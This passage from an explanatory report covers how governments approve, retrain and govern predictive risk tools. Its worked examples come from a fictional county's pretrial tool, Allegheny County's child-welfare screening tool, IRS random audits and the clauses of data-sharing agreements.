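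Publication puts some pressure on the force, because a police team that rejects advice has to do so in writing, where journalists and lawyers can read it. The committee also seems to have encouraged the force to abandon weak projects early. West Midlands PCC's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) commends the force's data scientists for being willing to drop a project that might be flawed. But a committee that meets every three months and hears several projects at a time can't examine every refit in detail. It is better suited to deciding whether a model should exist and which data it may use.

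### How small updates can add up to a worse model

All four arrangements can miss a problem that appears only over a series of updates. Suppose the county accepts any candidate whose measured AUC is no more than 0.01 below the current version's. Some allowance is necessary, because chance alone would often make an equally good version look slightly worse. But if each refit lowers the AUC by 0.008, every refit passes, and after ten the AUC has fallen from 0.675 to 0.595.

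Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the danger is greater with software because companies can change it quickly and cheaply. They also note that companies have sometimes changed medical products for commercial reasons, such as making comparison harder for competitors or selling a "new and improved" version.

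The simulations measure *sensitivity*, the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. A new version passes if it is at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. A series of updates can each pass this test and still make the model worse on both measures, even if the developer doesn't intend it. If one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 of sensitivity, both pass, but the model has lost 1.25 points on each measure.

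Comparing every candidate with the original version stops a steady decline. It fails if the model first improves a lot, because a version much worse than the current one can then replace it and still beat the original. The simulations covered both situations.

| Approval rule | Final sensitivity if proposals steadily worsen | Final sensitivity if proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
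| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The remedy, in the last row, is to test a candidate against every version that the regulator has ever approved, starting with the oldest, and to stop at the first failure. A candidate must pass every test to be approved. Feng and colleagues also limit errors over time. Repeated tests let more bad versions through, just as monthly testing produces more false alarms, so all tests within a moving window share one error allowance. In the simulations, this rule kept the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 periods below 0.2. A more generous variant gives the developer extra allowance whenever a version proves clearly better than earlier ones.

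The FDA's request for comparisons with both the original and the last version covers most of this, but it can miss a gradual decline that follows an improvement. Suppose a county's original tool has an AUC of 0.650, a good refit raises it to 0.700, and five later refits lose 0.008 each. If the county allows a loss of up to 0.01 in each comparison, all five pass, because each is within 0.01 of the version before it and still better than the original. The county ends up with an AUC of 0.660, which is 0.040 below the best version it has approved. Comparing each candidate with that 0.700 version would have stopped the decline at the second of the five refits.

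The stricter rule delays good updates. In the simulations where every proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the stricter rule, 77.1% when testing only against the last version and 79.0% when approving everything. The loss in sensitivity was larger for a model that started with very little data and learned as more arrived. It averaged 82.5% under the stricter rule and 92.2% when every update was approved, compared with 57.4% when it was never updated.

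Drift is a more serious difficulty because the error limits hold only if the ranking of versions stays fairly stable. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, the strict rule approved some versions that looked better at particular moments but were worse on average. Average sensitivity under the rule was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), covers approval rules intended to limit errors even when the population shifts.

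This problem is awkward for the county because it retrains in response to changed conditions. An old version whose predicted rates are now twice the real ones is too easy to beat. The county should therefore adjust the intercept of every approved version before testing it on the newest outcomes, so that a candidate has to perform better than the old weights do with an adjusted intercept.

### Speed against scrutiny

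The county can estimate the cost of delaying approval. Under the earlier assumptions, a year after its last retraining the old version relies on data that are 30 months out of date, and its wrong decisions cost $75,000 a month. A new version fitted to the latest outcomes would reduce that to $45,000 a month. Each month of review therefore costs $30,000, and a six-month review costs $180,000, on top of the staff time that is already a reason to retrain less often.

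A bad version can easily cost more. If it caused 20 extra wrong decisions a month, at $5,000 each, the errors would cost $1.8 million over the 18 months or so the county would need to see the increase in the outcomes. A six-month review would be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of preventing such a mistake. The chance seems likely to be that high for a full refit that relabels a fifth of the caseload, but probably not for a small change to the intercept, where a month of checks should be enough.

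The amount of scrutiny should therefore depend on the change. The oversight body could approve in advance a plan for intercept adjustments and small refits, and require public notice of each one. Each larger refit would need a comment period and the body's approval. A new purpose or a new kind of data, such as records on suspects, should go to a committee like the one in the West Midlands, but with the power to refuse.

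Feng and colleagues suggest something similar for medical software, with automatic rules for routine updates and a full analysis by human experts every couple of years. For the county, the experts would compare the current version with every earlier one on the latest outcomes. To make this possible, the county would have to keep all the old versions in working order and continue collecting all the data they use.

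## What data does retraining need, and who holds it?

To refit its pretrial tool, the fictional county needs six kinds of record about each person it scored, and at least four agencies hold them. Joining the records is slow and causes errors, most of which better matching can fix. Collecting more records would not solve two other problems: nobody learns how detained people would have behaved if judges had released them, and using the tool changes what happens to the people it scores.

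### The records for each person

| Record | Who holds it | Why the refit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood on the day of the score | Sheriff (charges), court (past missed dates), state justice department (past arrests) | Later copies may include events that came after the score |
| The score, the version and what the judge saw | Probation | Different versions may have led to different decisions |
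| The decision and any conditions | Court; sheriff for the release date | Only released people can have the outcome |
| Any override, with the reason | Probation or court | Officials may have known something the tool didn't |
| Services and supervision | Probation; outside treatment providers | They may have prevented the outcome |
| The outcome | Court (missed dates), state justice department (new arrests) | The refit learns to predict it |

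Suppose a probation department scores a man with one past arrest, a judge releases him, and police arrest him again five months later. If the county extracts his record two years later, it will show two arrests. A model fitted to such records would use the second arrest to predict itself. It would look excellent in testing but do worse in use, because the second arrest hasn't happened yet at booking.

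The score that an official saw may also differ from the one an analyst calculates later. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's human services department reports that a fault showed staff some wrong scores in the first year (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Researchers had both the displayed and the correct scores, so they could establish that staff decisions followed the correct ones more closely. For the riskiest reports, staff now see a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, so the county has to store what staff saw as well as the score.

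### How a failed match becomes "no outcome"

An analyst links the county's records to the state's arrest file by matching names, dates of birth and any identification numbers the agencies share. The file lists only people whom police have arrested, so if the analyst finds no new arrest for someone, either there wasn't one or the two agencies spelled the name differently. A simple matching program enters "no outcome" in both cases.

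Suppose matching fails for 25% of the county's small group of 300 people, whose names clerks often misspell, and for 5% of the other 2,700. The true outcome rate is 20% in both groups. The analyst would find 45 of the small group's 60 outcomes and 513 of the other 540, so the rates would appear to be 15% and 19%. A refit would give too little weight to any factor that is common in the small group. The opposite mistake, attaching a stranger's arrests to someone with a common name, makes people look riskier than they are.

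The county can catch many failed matches by checking the state's file for the arrest that put each person in jail. Nearly everyone it scored was there because of an arrest, so the file should contain it. If the analyst can't find that arrest, the match has failed and the person's outcome is unknown. The county should leave these people out of the refit, or at least flag them, and publish the share of failed matches in each group.

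Identifiers matter to outside reviewers too. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports that researchers had studied the Allegheny tool using data that lacked a unique identifier and a marker for families with an open case. They had to re-run their analysis once they had both.

Developers also need to know who is related to whom. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) states that the reported AUC of the first version of Allegheny's model, between 0.769 and 0.783, was too high. The developers had put some children in the training data and their siblings in the test data, so the model was tested partly on families it had been trained on.

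### Outcomes for some people only

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues described the missing outcomes of detained people as a *selective labels* problem, using bail decisions as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. In child welfare, for example, an agency may have data on foster care placements only for the families it investigates.

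Suppose 200 people in the county have each missed two court dates. Judges release the 100 who have a relative or employer in court to vouch for them, and detain the others. The outcome occurs for 20% of those released and would have occurred for 40% of those detained. The true rate for all 200 is therefore 30%, but the records show 20%. Ten years of records would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be 20%.

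A tool fitted to these records estimates the risk of people whom a judge has already considered safe enough to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that officials want to know how risky a person is before anyone has decided whether to release them. If judges start relying on the score instead of their own assessment of the defendant, they will release riskier people than the score suggests.

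Without further assumptions, the county can only put the true rate within a range. It knows of 20 outcomes among the 200 people, and the 100 it detained could have added anywhere from none to 100, so the true rate is between 10% and 60%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the same difficulty for the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness. If judges knew things that the records leave out, the trade-off can be only partly determined. Determining it exactly requires assuming that release was unrelated to risk among people with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of person had some chance of release. Both assumptions are doubtful for pretrial decisions. The second may fail in New Hampshire, for example, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no outcome data for them.

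Recording a zero outcome for detained people is worse than leaving them out of the data. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) shows that an algorithm can reproduce officials' bias if its developers assume a zero outcome for everyone the officials did not select. In the example, this assumption would reduce the apparent rate from 20% to 10%. A group would look safer the more often judges detained its members.

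### When using the tool changes the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to 1928 work on economic forecasting.

Suppose people in the county's high-risk group have a 40% chance of the outcome without supervision, and supervision by probation officers halves that chance. The county supervises everyone whose predicted chance is 30% or more, and retrains the tool on the latest outcomes.

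| Version | Predicted chance | Does the county supervise the group? | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Each version accurately describes the records that developers fitted it to, and each is wrong about the people it goes on to score. The county releases 50 high-risk people a month, so version 2 causes 10 extra outcomes a month. The first month's results would take 19 months to appear in a report. By then the county would have released 950 people without supervision, which would eventually lead to about 190 extra missed court dates or arrests. (A count of court dates missed within three months might reveal the problem sooner.)

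In an earlier example, people with a predicted chance of 40% had an actual rate of 20%, and the remedy was to lower the scores. That remedy is right if something outside the tool reduced the risk, such as text reminders for everyone. But if supervision prompted by high scores reduced it, lowering the scores would end the supervision that keeps the rate at 20%. The scores and outcomes look the same in both cases, so the county needs the supervision records to tell which case applies.

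Perdomo and colleagues analyze what happens when developers keep refitting. They write D(θ) for the mix of people and outcomes that results from using a model with weights θ. Each refit chooses the weights that minimize the average error, or loss, on data produced under the previous version:

θ(next) = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ(current))

A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it on the results of its own use gives the same weights. "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that repeated refitting approaches a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the weights change, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If these conditions aren't met, refitting may never settle. The county's rule doesn't meet them, because moving a score from 31% to 29% removes all of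 a person's supervision at once.

If supervision increased gradually with the score, the refits could settle. Suppose the observed rate is always 40% minus half the score. A score of 40% leads to a rate of 20%, and successive refits then give 30%, 25% and 27.5%, settling at about 26.7%. That figure correctly predicts the rate under the supervision people now get, but an officer deciding whether to supervise someone needs the rate without supervision, which is 40%.

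A more accurate model can make people worse off. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which scores push outcomes in the direction they predict, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. With illustrative values in their formula (μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2), two groups have outcome rates of 60% and 40% if everyone gets the same score. Repeated refitting settles at predictions of 62.5% and 37.5%, which match the resulting rates, but the model with the lowest average error predicts 66.7% and 33.3%. Its exaggerated scores push the real rates to 63.3% and 36.7%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

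In one simulation, a bank kept refitting a credit model while applicants changed facts such as their number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot. The simulation treated its dataset as the whole population, so an agency with small samples would probably find it harder to reach a stable model.

Feedback can also build up over one person's life. In *Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Risk Assessments*, Laufer simulated people whom officials assess repeatedly. Each high-risk label makes the next more likely. Everyone starts with a 50% chance of a high-risk label. A first high-risk label raises that chance to 67%, and a first low-risk label lowers it to 33%. Later labels change it by less. In the long run, people's chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so about a fifth of people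 end up above 80%.

The simulations also showed that a bias between groups could grow from undetectable to visible. Most validation studies would miss this because they follow people for only a year or two after a single score. But Laufer assumes that a high-risk label increases later risk, so the simulations can't show how large the effect is in real courts or whether helpful supervision would reverse it.

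Allegheny County has some evidence that its screening tool affected the outcome it predicts. Stanford researchers compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that fewer children in the later group were removed from home in the six months after an investigation. For abuse reports, which staff must investigate whatever the score, the fall was smaller and could easily be due to chance. The tool predicts removal, so retraining on the later records would use a removal rate that the tool may have lowered. The evidence is only suggestive, because the pandemic and other policy changes came in the same period.

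### Remedies that use existing decisions

The cheapest remedy is to record every decision and service with its date. But this can mean giving a court tool's developers records of drug or mental health treatment, and some people may avoid treatment if they know their records could be shared this way. The county could limit the risk by recording only that a person received a service, and when.

With these records, developers can include supervision in the model:

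log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx + cs

Here, s is 1 for people under supervision and 0 for everyone else. If supervision reduces the chance from 40% to 20%, c is about −0.98. Setting s to 0 for everyone gives the rate without supervision. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticizes many methods for ignoring this effect of decisions on outcomes.

The calculation works only if comparable people went without supervision. If the county supervises everyone above the cut-off, it has nobody to compare them with. If officers exempt people who seem reliable, and 25% of the people they exempt have the outcome, supervision will appear to reduce risk only from 25% to 20%.

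Differences between officials can help fill gaps in outcome data if cases reach them more or less at random. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 60% of similar defendants, the outcomes of those the first judge releases provide evidence about people the second would detain. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses the near-random assignment of hotline screeners and investigators to study racial disparities in foster care. This approach doesn't change how families are treated, because it uses differences between officials that already exist.

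It is not available everywhere. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that Allegheny's screeners did not seem to receive reports at random, so they could only estimate ranges. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Afterwards the gap was 6.2 to 7.2 points. (Two of the three authors helped to build the tool.)

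Developers can also use experts' agreement in place of missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a 2021 paper on missing outcomes at child-abuse hotlines, reports simulations in which this method gave the best results except in its known failure case. The method is risky for pretrial tools because judges may agree with each other for a bad reason.

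Records from before a tool came into use are worth keeping because the tool did not influence them. The second version of Allegheny's tool, introduced in November 2018, used reports from April 2010 to July 2014, so even the newest were more than four years old. They also predated a change at the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania widened its definition of child abuse and the range of people who must report it. *AI Mismatches* (2025) gives this change as a cause of inconsistent training data. Older data don't solve the selective labels problem either. Of 82,211 records, the developers could use only the 45,801 for children whose reports staff had investigated.

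### Random samples

Random selection can deal with both problems without assumptions about why officials decided as they did. The county could withhold supervision from a random tenth of its high-risk group, or 60 of 600 people a year. If 40% of them missed a court date or were arrested, compared with 20% of the others, the county would have about an 86% chance of detecting the difference from one year's data. Withholding supervision from these 60 people would cause about 12 extra missed court dates or arrests a year, compared with 120 if the county mistakenly withdrew supervision from the whole group.

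Learning how detained people would behave if released would do much more harm. To estimate a rate near 40% to within five points, the county would have to release about 370 people whom judges would otherwise detain, and about 150 of them would miss court or be arrested again. Some of those arrests would be for crimes with victims. Detaining people at random would be indefensible. In child welfare, random investigations would bring officials into homes without good reason, and ignoring high-risk reports at random could leave a child in danger.

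A milder option is to randomize only whether officials see the score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran such an experiment with a child-protection tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospitalizations for child injuries. Such an experiment can measure the tool's effect, but it doesn't provide outcome data for people whom officials would screen out with or without the score.

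### Random audits at the US tax agency

Tax agencies can use random samples more easily, because an unnecessary audit takes up an honest taxpayer's time and causes worry but doesn't take away their liberty. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a sample of individual returns under its National Research Program. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the IRS uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and improper payments, and to update the models that select returns for ordinary audits. Ordinary audits are poorly suited to updating those models because they concentrate on returns that already look suspicious.

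| Tax year | Approximate sample | How the IRS chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2006 | 12,800 | Random within groups |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Random within groups |
| 2018 | 4,000 | Random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models, with every return eligible |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 as in 2020, plus 2,500 likely to produce large tax changes |

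The IRS draws the 1,500 returns at random from groups that AI models help to define. It forms some of these groups according to how much they might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance. Every return has a chance of selection, so statisticians can still weight the results to represent all taxpayers. The IRS picks the other 2,500 returns for their high predicted tax change, which may bring in more money but reintroduces the selective labels problem. The part of the 2021 sample that represents all taxpayers is therefore only about a tenth the size of the 2015 sample.

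Shrinking the sample makes changes in small groups especially hard to detect. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns a year claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. If 20% of these returns contained an error, the error rate would now have to rise by about 7.5 percentage points between two years for the IRS to detect the change reliably, compared with about 3 points before.

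Even in random audits, examiners miss some unpaid tax. When the IRS adjusts for this, its estimate of the tax individuals underreport rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO found that the IRS had not studied what causes the difference. The results also take years to arrive, and the IRS didn't publish its estimate for 2014 to 2016 until October 2022.

Having random data doesn't ensure that an agency updates its models. In a separate review, GAO found that some risk scores in another IRS audit-selection program had not changed since 2001. According to GAO, the IRS now plans yearly performance checks for the AI models that choose the research sample, and updates when new data show a need. But in May 2025, IRS officials said they had put work on a process for validating the models on hold because of competing priorities. The agency's workforce fell from 102,113 to 75,702 in about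 a year, according to PBS News' *Watchdog warns Trump's budget bill could complicate 2026 tax filing season* (2025), so larger samples seem unlikely.

### One-off transfers or a standing database

An agency can request data separately for each project or use a database that continuously links people's records. Many child-welfare agencies need neither for a basic model. According to the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* from the US think tank FREOPP, most models use records the agency already holds, and some states deliberately exclude other sources.

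Project-by-project sharing exposes fewer records, and another agency can refuse a request it considers unjustified. But every refit needs new permission, a new extract and new matching. For their Colorado study, Grimon and Mills obtained a limited dataset from the state's hospital association. A transfer like that can be enough for one study, but it won't show how the tool performs the following year.

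Allegheny County has a standing data warehouse, which supplied the first version of its tool with child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and public benefits records. That version combined two logistic regression models, one predicting a child's removal from home and the other a new report. Version 2 predicted only removal, partly because repeated reports can reflect custody disputes and because reporting is the stage where Black children are most overrepresented. Version 2 also added birth records and the allegations to the data, and used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors.

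The meaning of the warehouse's records changed over time. By version 2, public benefits data no longer matched the data that developers had used for version 1. Changes in diagnosis codes also made old and new behavioral health records impossible to reconcile, so the developers dropped most of those fields even though the records were still arriving. A standing database therefore needs a log of every change in what a field means, and a data-sharing agreement can require one.

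Deleting old reports protects families, but it also limits later studies by removing evidence of what happened before a tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues, for example, could not use abuse reports from before 2015 as a comparison group because the records had been expunged.

Some of the most useful records were outside the warehouse. The developers separately linked data from Pittsburgh's children's hospital, which records injuries whether or not the county investigates a family. This partly addresses the selective labels problem. For version 2, the odds of an injury visit were 1.73 times as high for children in the high-risk group as for others. The odds ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, so the scores were less informative about injuries to Black children.

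Critics quoted by the Pulitzer Center object that the tool's data mostly describe poor people. Families who use public services leave records that families who pay privately do not, and adding more public databases could worsen this imbalance. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, examines how such design choices can work as policy decisions. That is a good reason to decide in public which databases a tool may use, even when the agency can lawfully access them all.

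A standing database makes refitting easier, but an agency still has to do it. The methodology report for the first version (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) lists a "six month rebuild" among the next steps. The county kept version 1 for more than two years. It updated the model again in 2019, after the available data changed, and began using version 3 that July. Rittenhouse et al. (2026) still describe version 3 as the latest, and Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as in use. The county therefore appears to have kept the same version for about seven years, despite having most of the records for a refit in one place.

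## What should a data-sharing agreement say?

Kemp and Hawn Nelson (2025), in *Finding a Way Forward*, point out that Allegheny County's own agencies share records without a legal agreement, because the county is one legal entity and would be signing a contract with itself. The fictional county does need agreements, because its court and the state justice department are separate bodies, and nobody can test the pretrial tool properly without their records. The terms of those agreements determine whether the county can report on the tool, retrain it, and keep the new version if it stops receiving data.

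The guide comes from Actionable Intelligence for Social Policy (AISP), a University of Pennsylvania program that helps governments link their records, and it includes templates that a county could copy. The templates suit research projects better than a model that officials use for years, and several of their standard clauses would hinder testing or retraining such a model.

### A memorandum, an agreement and a license

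The guide recommends a different document for each level of the arrangement. Suppose the fictional county's data office hosts the linked records.

| Document | Who signs | What it covers | In the fictional county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | The host and every agency that supplies data | Shared purpose, how the agencies make decisions, how others can join | One |
| Data-sharing agreement | The host and one supplying agency | Transfer, storage and handling of that agency's records | Four: sheriff, probation, court, state justice department |
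| Data use license | The host and one user of the linked data | Permitted use, fields, named staff, end date | One each for the yearly report, a retraining project and an outside audit |

North Carolina's health department estimated that standard documents cut the staff time needed for each project's legal agreements by 80%. The documents' names vary from place to place, and AISP (2025) notes that some sites use a data-sharing agreement as their founding document instead of a memorandum.

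A duty that the county depends on may not be enforceable if it is only in the memorandum. US courts have enforced some memoranda and refused to enforce others, depending on how specific the terms were and whether the parties meant to be bound. Kemp and Hawn Nelson therefore advise putting enforceable duties in a more formal contract. For the county, these would include the state's duty to send arrest records on set dates.

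### Legal authority and purpose

Each agreement should cite the statute, executive order or regulation that allows the transfer. Without a citation, a lawyer who questions the transfer may stop it, which would also stop the county's reports.

The purpose clause matters most for retraining. According to Kemp and Hawn Nelson, most US state and federal laws permit agencies to share identifiable records for evaluation, audit and research. Revalidation is a kind of evaluation, but retraining is harder to fit under any of the three because it produces a new version that will score people. If the agreement allows the county to use the data only "to monitor the accuracy of the tool", the county could find that the tool's predicted rates are twice the real ones and have no permission to refit it. The county could probably still adjust the intercept, since that requires little more than the overall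 outcome rate, which it may already have published.

Under the AISP template, a substantive change to a license goes back to a committee, and every agency whose data the project uses must approve it. If the committee meets quarterly, the county could wait three months, which would cost $90,000 at the earlier estimate of $30,000 for each month a better version is delayed. Any agency could also refuse. To avoid this, the county should name revalidation, recalibration and retraining separately in the original agreement.

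The clause should also prohibit some uses. An analyst who links the county's releases to statewide arrests will learn which people on pretrial release have been arrested elsewhere. If the analyst can pass this on to probation officers, a test of the tool becomes a way of monitoring those people. The template bars users from tracking or contacting anyone in the data, and the county should keep that rule.

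The agreement can't keep all of the surrounding text, though, because the same sentence bars users from linking the data to other records about the same person, and analysts have to do that to measure outcomes. The agreement should assign the linking to the data office and apply the ban to everyone else.

### Fields, delivery dates and changes

A vague field list can lead the state to send the wrong outcome data. If the agreement lists only "criminal history", the state could send convictions when the tool predicts arrests, and the tool would appear to overestimate risk. The template's data inventory is a good example to follow. It lists each variable by name, with its type and known quality problems, and separately lists the data that the agency can't share, with the legal reason.

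The list also has to include some records that don't look necessary. For example, the county needs the state's file to include the arrest that led to each person's booking so that it can detect failed matches. A privacy officer might reasonably limit the file to arrests made after release, which would exclude those records.

The biggest gap in the template is that it doesn't require the agency to supply any data, and one clause explicitly rules out such an obligation. That suits an agency that expects occasional research requests, but a county that signed it would be allowed to receive arrest records without being entitled to them. The state could skip a year without breaking the agreement. Some counties have stopped supplying data even where a law required regular reviews. The county needs delivery dates, such as the 15th of each month, and a rule on what happens when the state misses one.

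The agreement should also require advance notice when an agency changes its codes or its computer system. Suppose the state introduces new offense codes on July 1, and the analyst's program recognizes only the old ones. If arrests make up half the county's outcomes, the monthly count would fall from about 50 to 25. The county's control chart detects only increases, so it would not raise an alarm. The tool would seem to overestimate risk, and if the county recalibrated it on these figures, everyone's score would fall for no good reason.

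The template is little help here. Under its license, the user accepts the quality of the data and has 60 days to ask about missing fields or doubtful matches. The host and the supplying agencies don't commit to explaining complex matching. An analyst may not notice a problem until a model produces odd results in testing months later. A better clause would require 90 days' notice of any change, a table converting old codes to new ones and a sample file for testing.

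### Security, retention and sealed records

A county could use the template's security rules with little change. They require encrypted transfer, limit access to named staff who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and require the host to report a serious breach within 24 hours. A county with weaker rules risks a breach, after which the other agencies may stop sharing their data.

Its retention period is too short for the county's three-yearly fairness check. The host deletes the linked data 12 months after passing them to the user. If the county's analyst received the linked file for 2024 releases in early 2026, the host would delete it in early 2027. The check pools the releases of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the last of those outcomes won't be ready until 2028. Saved totals would be enough for a simple comparison of rates, but developers can't refit a model on them. The county should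 keep the individual records for about five years and store the names separately.

People have good reason to object to long retention, especially when a court has sealed their records. If the agreement doesn't mention sealing, a sealed arrest may keep raising the person's score and will stay in the data for the next refit. Corrections raise the same problem, because a clerk may fix the court's record of a charge entered under the wrong name without anyone telling the county.

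The state can fix this by sending a list of sealed and corrected records with each delivery. The data office then updates its live scoring records within days and leaves the sealed arrests out of the next training file. The county's snapshots for reviewers are harder to handle because nobody is supposed to edit them. Where the law requires deletion, the office should delete the record from the snapshot too and log how many it has removed. Reviewers can then use the log to explain why their figures differ slightly from the original ones.

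### Auditors, publication and small numbers

Under the template, only the people named in a license may see the data. An auditor whom the oversight body appoints two years later isn't named, so giving that person the data would breach the agreement, and the oversight body would have to take the county's figures on trust. Federal agencies that match benefit records have to provide for this kind of access. The federal regulation *13 C.F.R. § 102.40*, which covers the Small Business Administration, requires matching agreements to give the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, access to the records needed to check compliance. The county's agreement should give its oversight body similar access and the right to appoint an outside expert.

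Small-number rules stop readers from working out what happened to a particular person. The AISP template forbids publishing a figure based on fewer than 15 people, or a percentage that would reveal such a figure. This rule is reasonable, but it could have hidden the county's most important result, which was a month when the tool's predictions were twice the real rates. The low, medium and high groups had 5, 10 and 10 outcomes that month, so the county could have published only the total of 25. Over a full year at the same rates, the figures would be 60, 120 and 120, and the county could publish them all. Public calibration tables should therefore cover at least a year, and the oversight body should receive monthly tables in confidence.

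The template also requires users to show their findings to a committee of the supplying agencies, whose members must confirm in writing that the findings are ready for release. This may be a useful check on a university study, but with a report on a deployed model, it would let the agencies that use the model delay bad news about it indefinitely. The agencies should instead have a few weeks to point out factual errors and privacy risks, and the county should then publish the report.

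### Companies that build or run the tool

A data-sharing agreement binds only the agencies that sign it, so if a company runs the county's tool, the county's contract with the company needs matching terms. Recent US federal purchases suggest that buyers often leave such terms out. GAO reviewed 13 federal AI purchases in a 2026 report. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said they could not share one model's damage assessments with federal and state partners because FEMA had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. For another tool, FEMA used an existing contract to save time, then found that the contract did not let it require testing after the award. FEMA has since retired both tools.

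A county could make the same mistakes when it buys a pretrial tool. It might discover afterwards that it is not allowed to give the scores to the state's auditor, or that the supplier has no duty to help with revalidation. The supplier might also use the county's arrest records to improve a product it sells elsewhere.

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, which covers federal purchases of AI, directs agencies to specify in the contract who owns what. It says they should use test data that the vendor can't see for independent evaluations, so a county that shares its records with a supplier for retraining should hold back the newest year, as it would with its own developers. The memorandum also asks agencies to share standard contract clauses, but GAO found that four of the five agencies it reviewed had no process for collecting what they had learned. A county may therefore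 not find many clauses that others have tried.

### Can the county keep the model when the agreement ends?

Under the AISP template, either side can end the data-sharing agreement on 60 days' notice. If the state did so, about 2,500 people the county had released before the notice would still be in their 12-month follow-up when the data stopped, and the county would never learn their full outcomes. Twelve months' notice would let everyone released before the notice complete the follow-up.

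The template doesn't cover models that developers have already fitted to the state's records. When a license ends, the user must destroy the data and may not keep "any derivative files that can be used in concert with other information" without written permission. A fitted model is derived from the data and works only when someone combines it with information about a new person, so on a literal reading, the state could make the county delete its pretrial tool. A court might well decide that the clause covers only copies and extracts of the records, but the agreement should settle this before a dispute arises.

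One reason to keep the model is that a points tool or small regression contains a few dozen numbers and no individual records. Another is that the county would need it to reproduce a score that a defendant challenges later.

Even a model's few dozen weights can reveal something about individuals. When developers fit a logistic regression in the usual way, the predicted chances for everyone in the training data who shares a factor add up to the number of those people who had the outcome. Suppose only three people in the data faced a particular rare charge. Anyone who has the weights and knows the three people's other details can add up their predicted chances. If the total is 3, all three missed court or were arrested again. The county can reduce this risk by applying the 15-person rule to the model itself and merging any factor shared by fewer than 15 people with another.

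More complex models can retain much more data. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a GAO report on privacy, cites warnings from a panel of 12 experts that personal data can persist in AI systems and be difficult to remove, and that sensitive data can be hard to separate from a finished product. GAO found that federal guidance fully addressed two of ten privacy challenges the panel had raised, neither of which was the problem of separating data from products. The guidance includes sound advice not to assume that a model carries the same privacy risk as the data behind it, but that advice doesn't cover what an agency should do when a supplier of data wants its records back.

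Once the arrest records stop, nobody can fully check a county's simple tool, and it may drift for years unnoticed. This is probably a stronger objection to keeping the tool than privacy is. The county should therefore be allowed to use the tool only while it can still test it. A reasonable clause would forbid further refitting on the state's records and let the county use the current version for up to 12 months after the last delivery. The county would then have to withdraw the tool unless it had found another source of outcomes. It could keep a locked copy for as long as people can challenge old scores. If the state ended the agreement because the county had misused the data, the county should have to stop using the tool at once, since otherwise it would benefit from the misuse.

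### US computer matching agreements

For some federal data, the law limits how long an agreement can last. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act, applies when agencies use computers to compare federal personnel and payroll records, or to compare records so they can check eligibility for federal benefits or recover benefit payments or debts. It covers matches between a federal agency and a state or local one. Ortiz (2022) explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* that the Act doesn't itself authorize any match, so the agencies need authority from another law.

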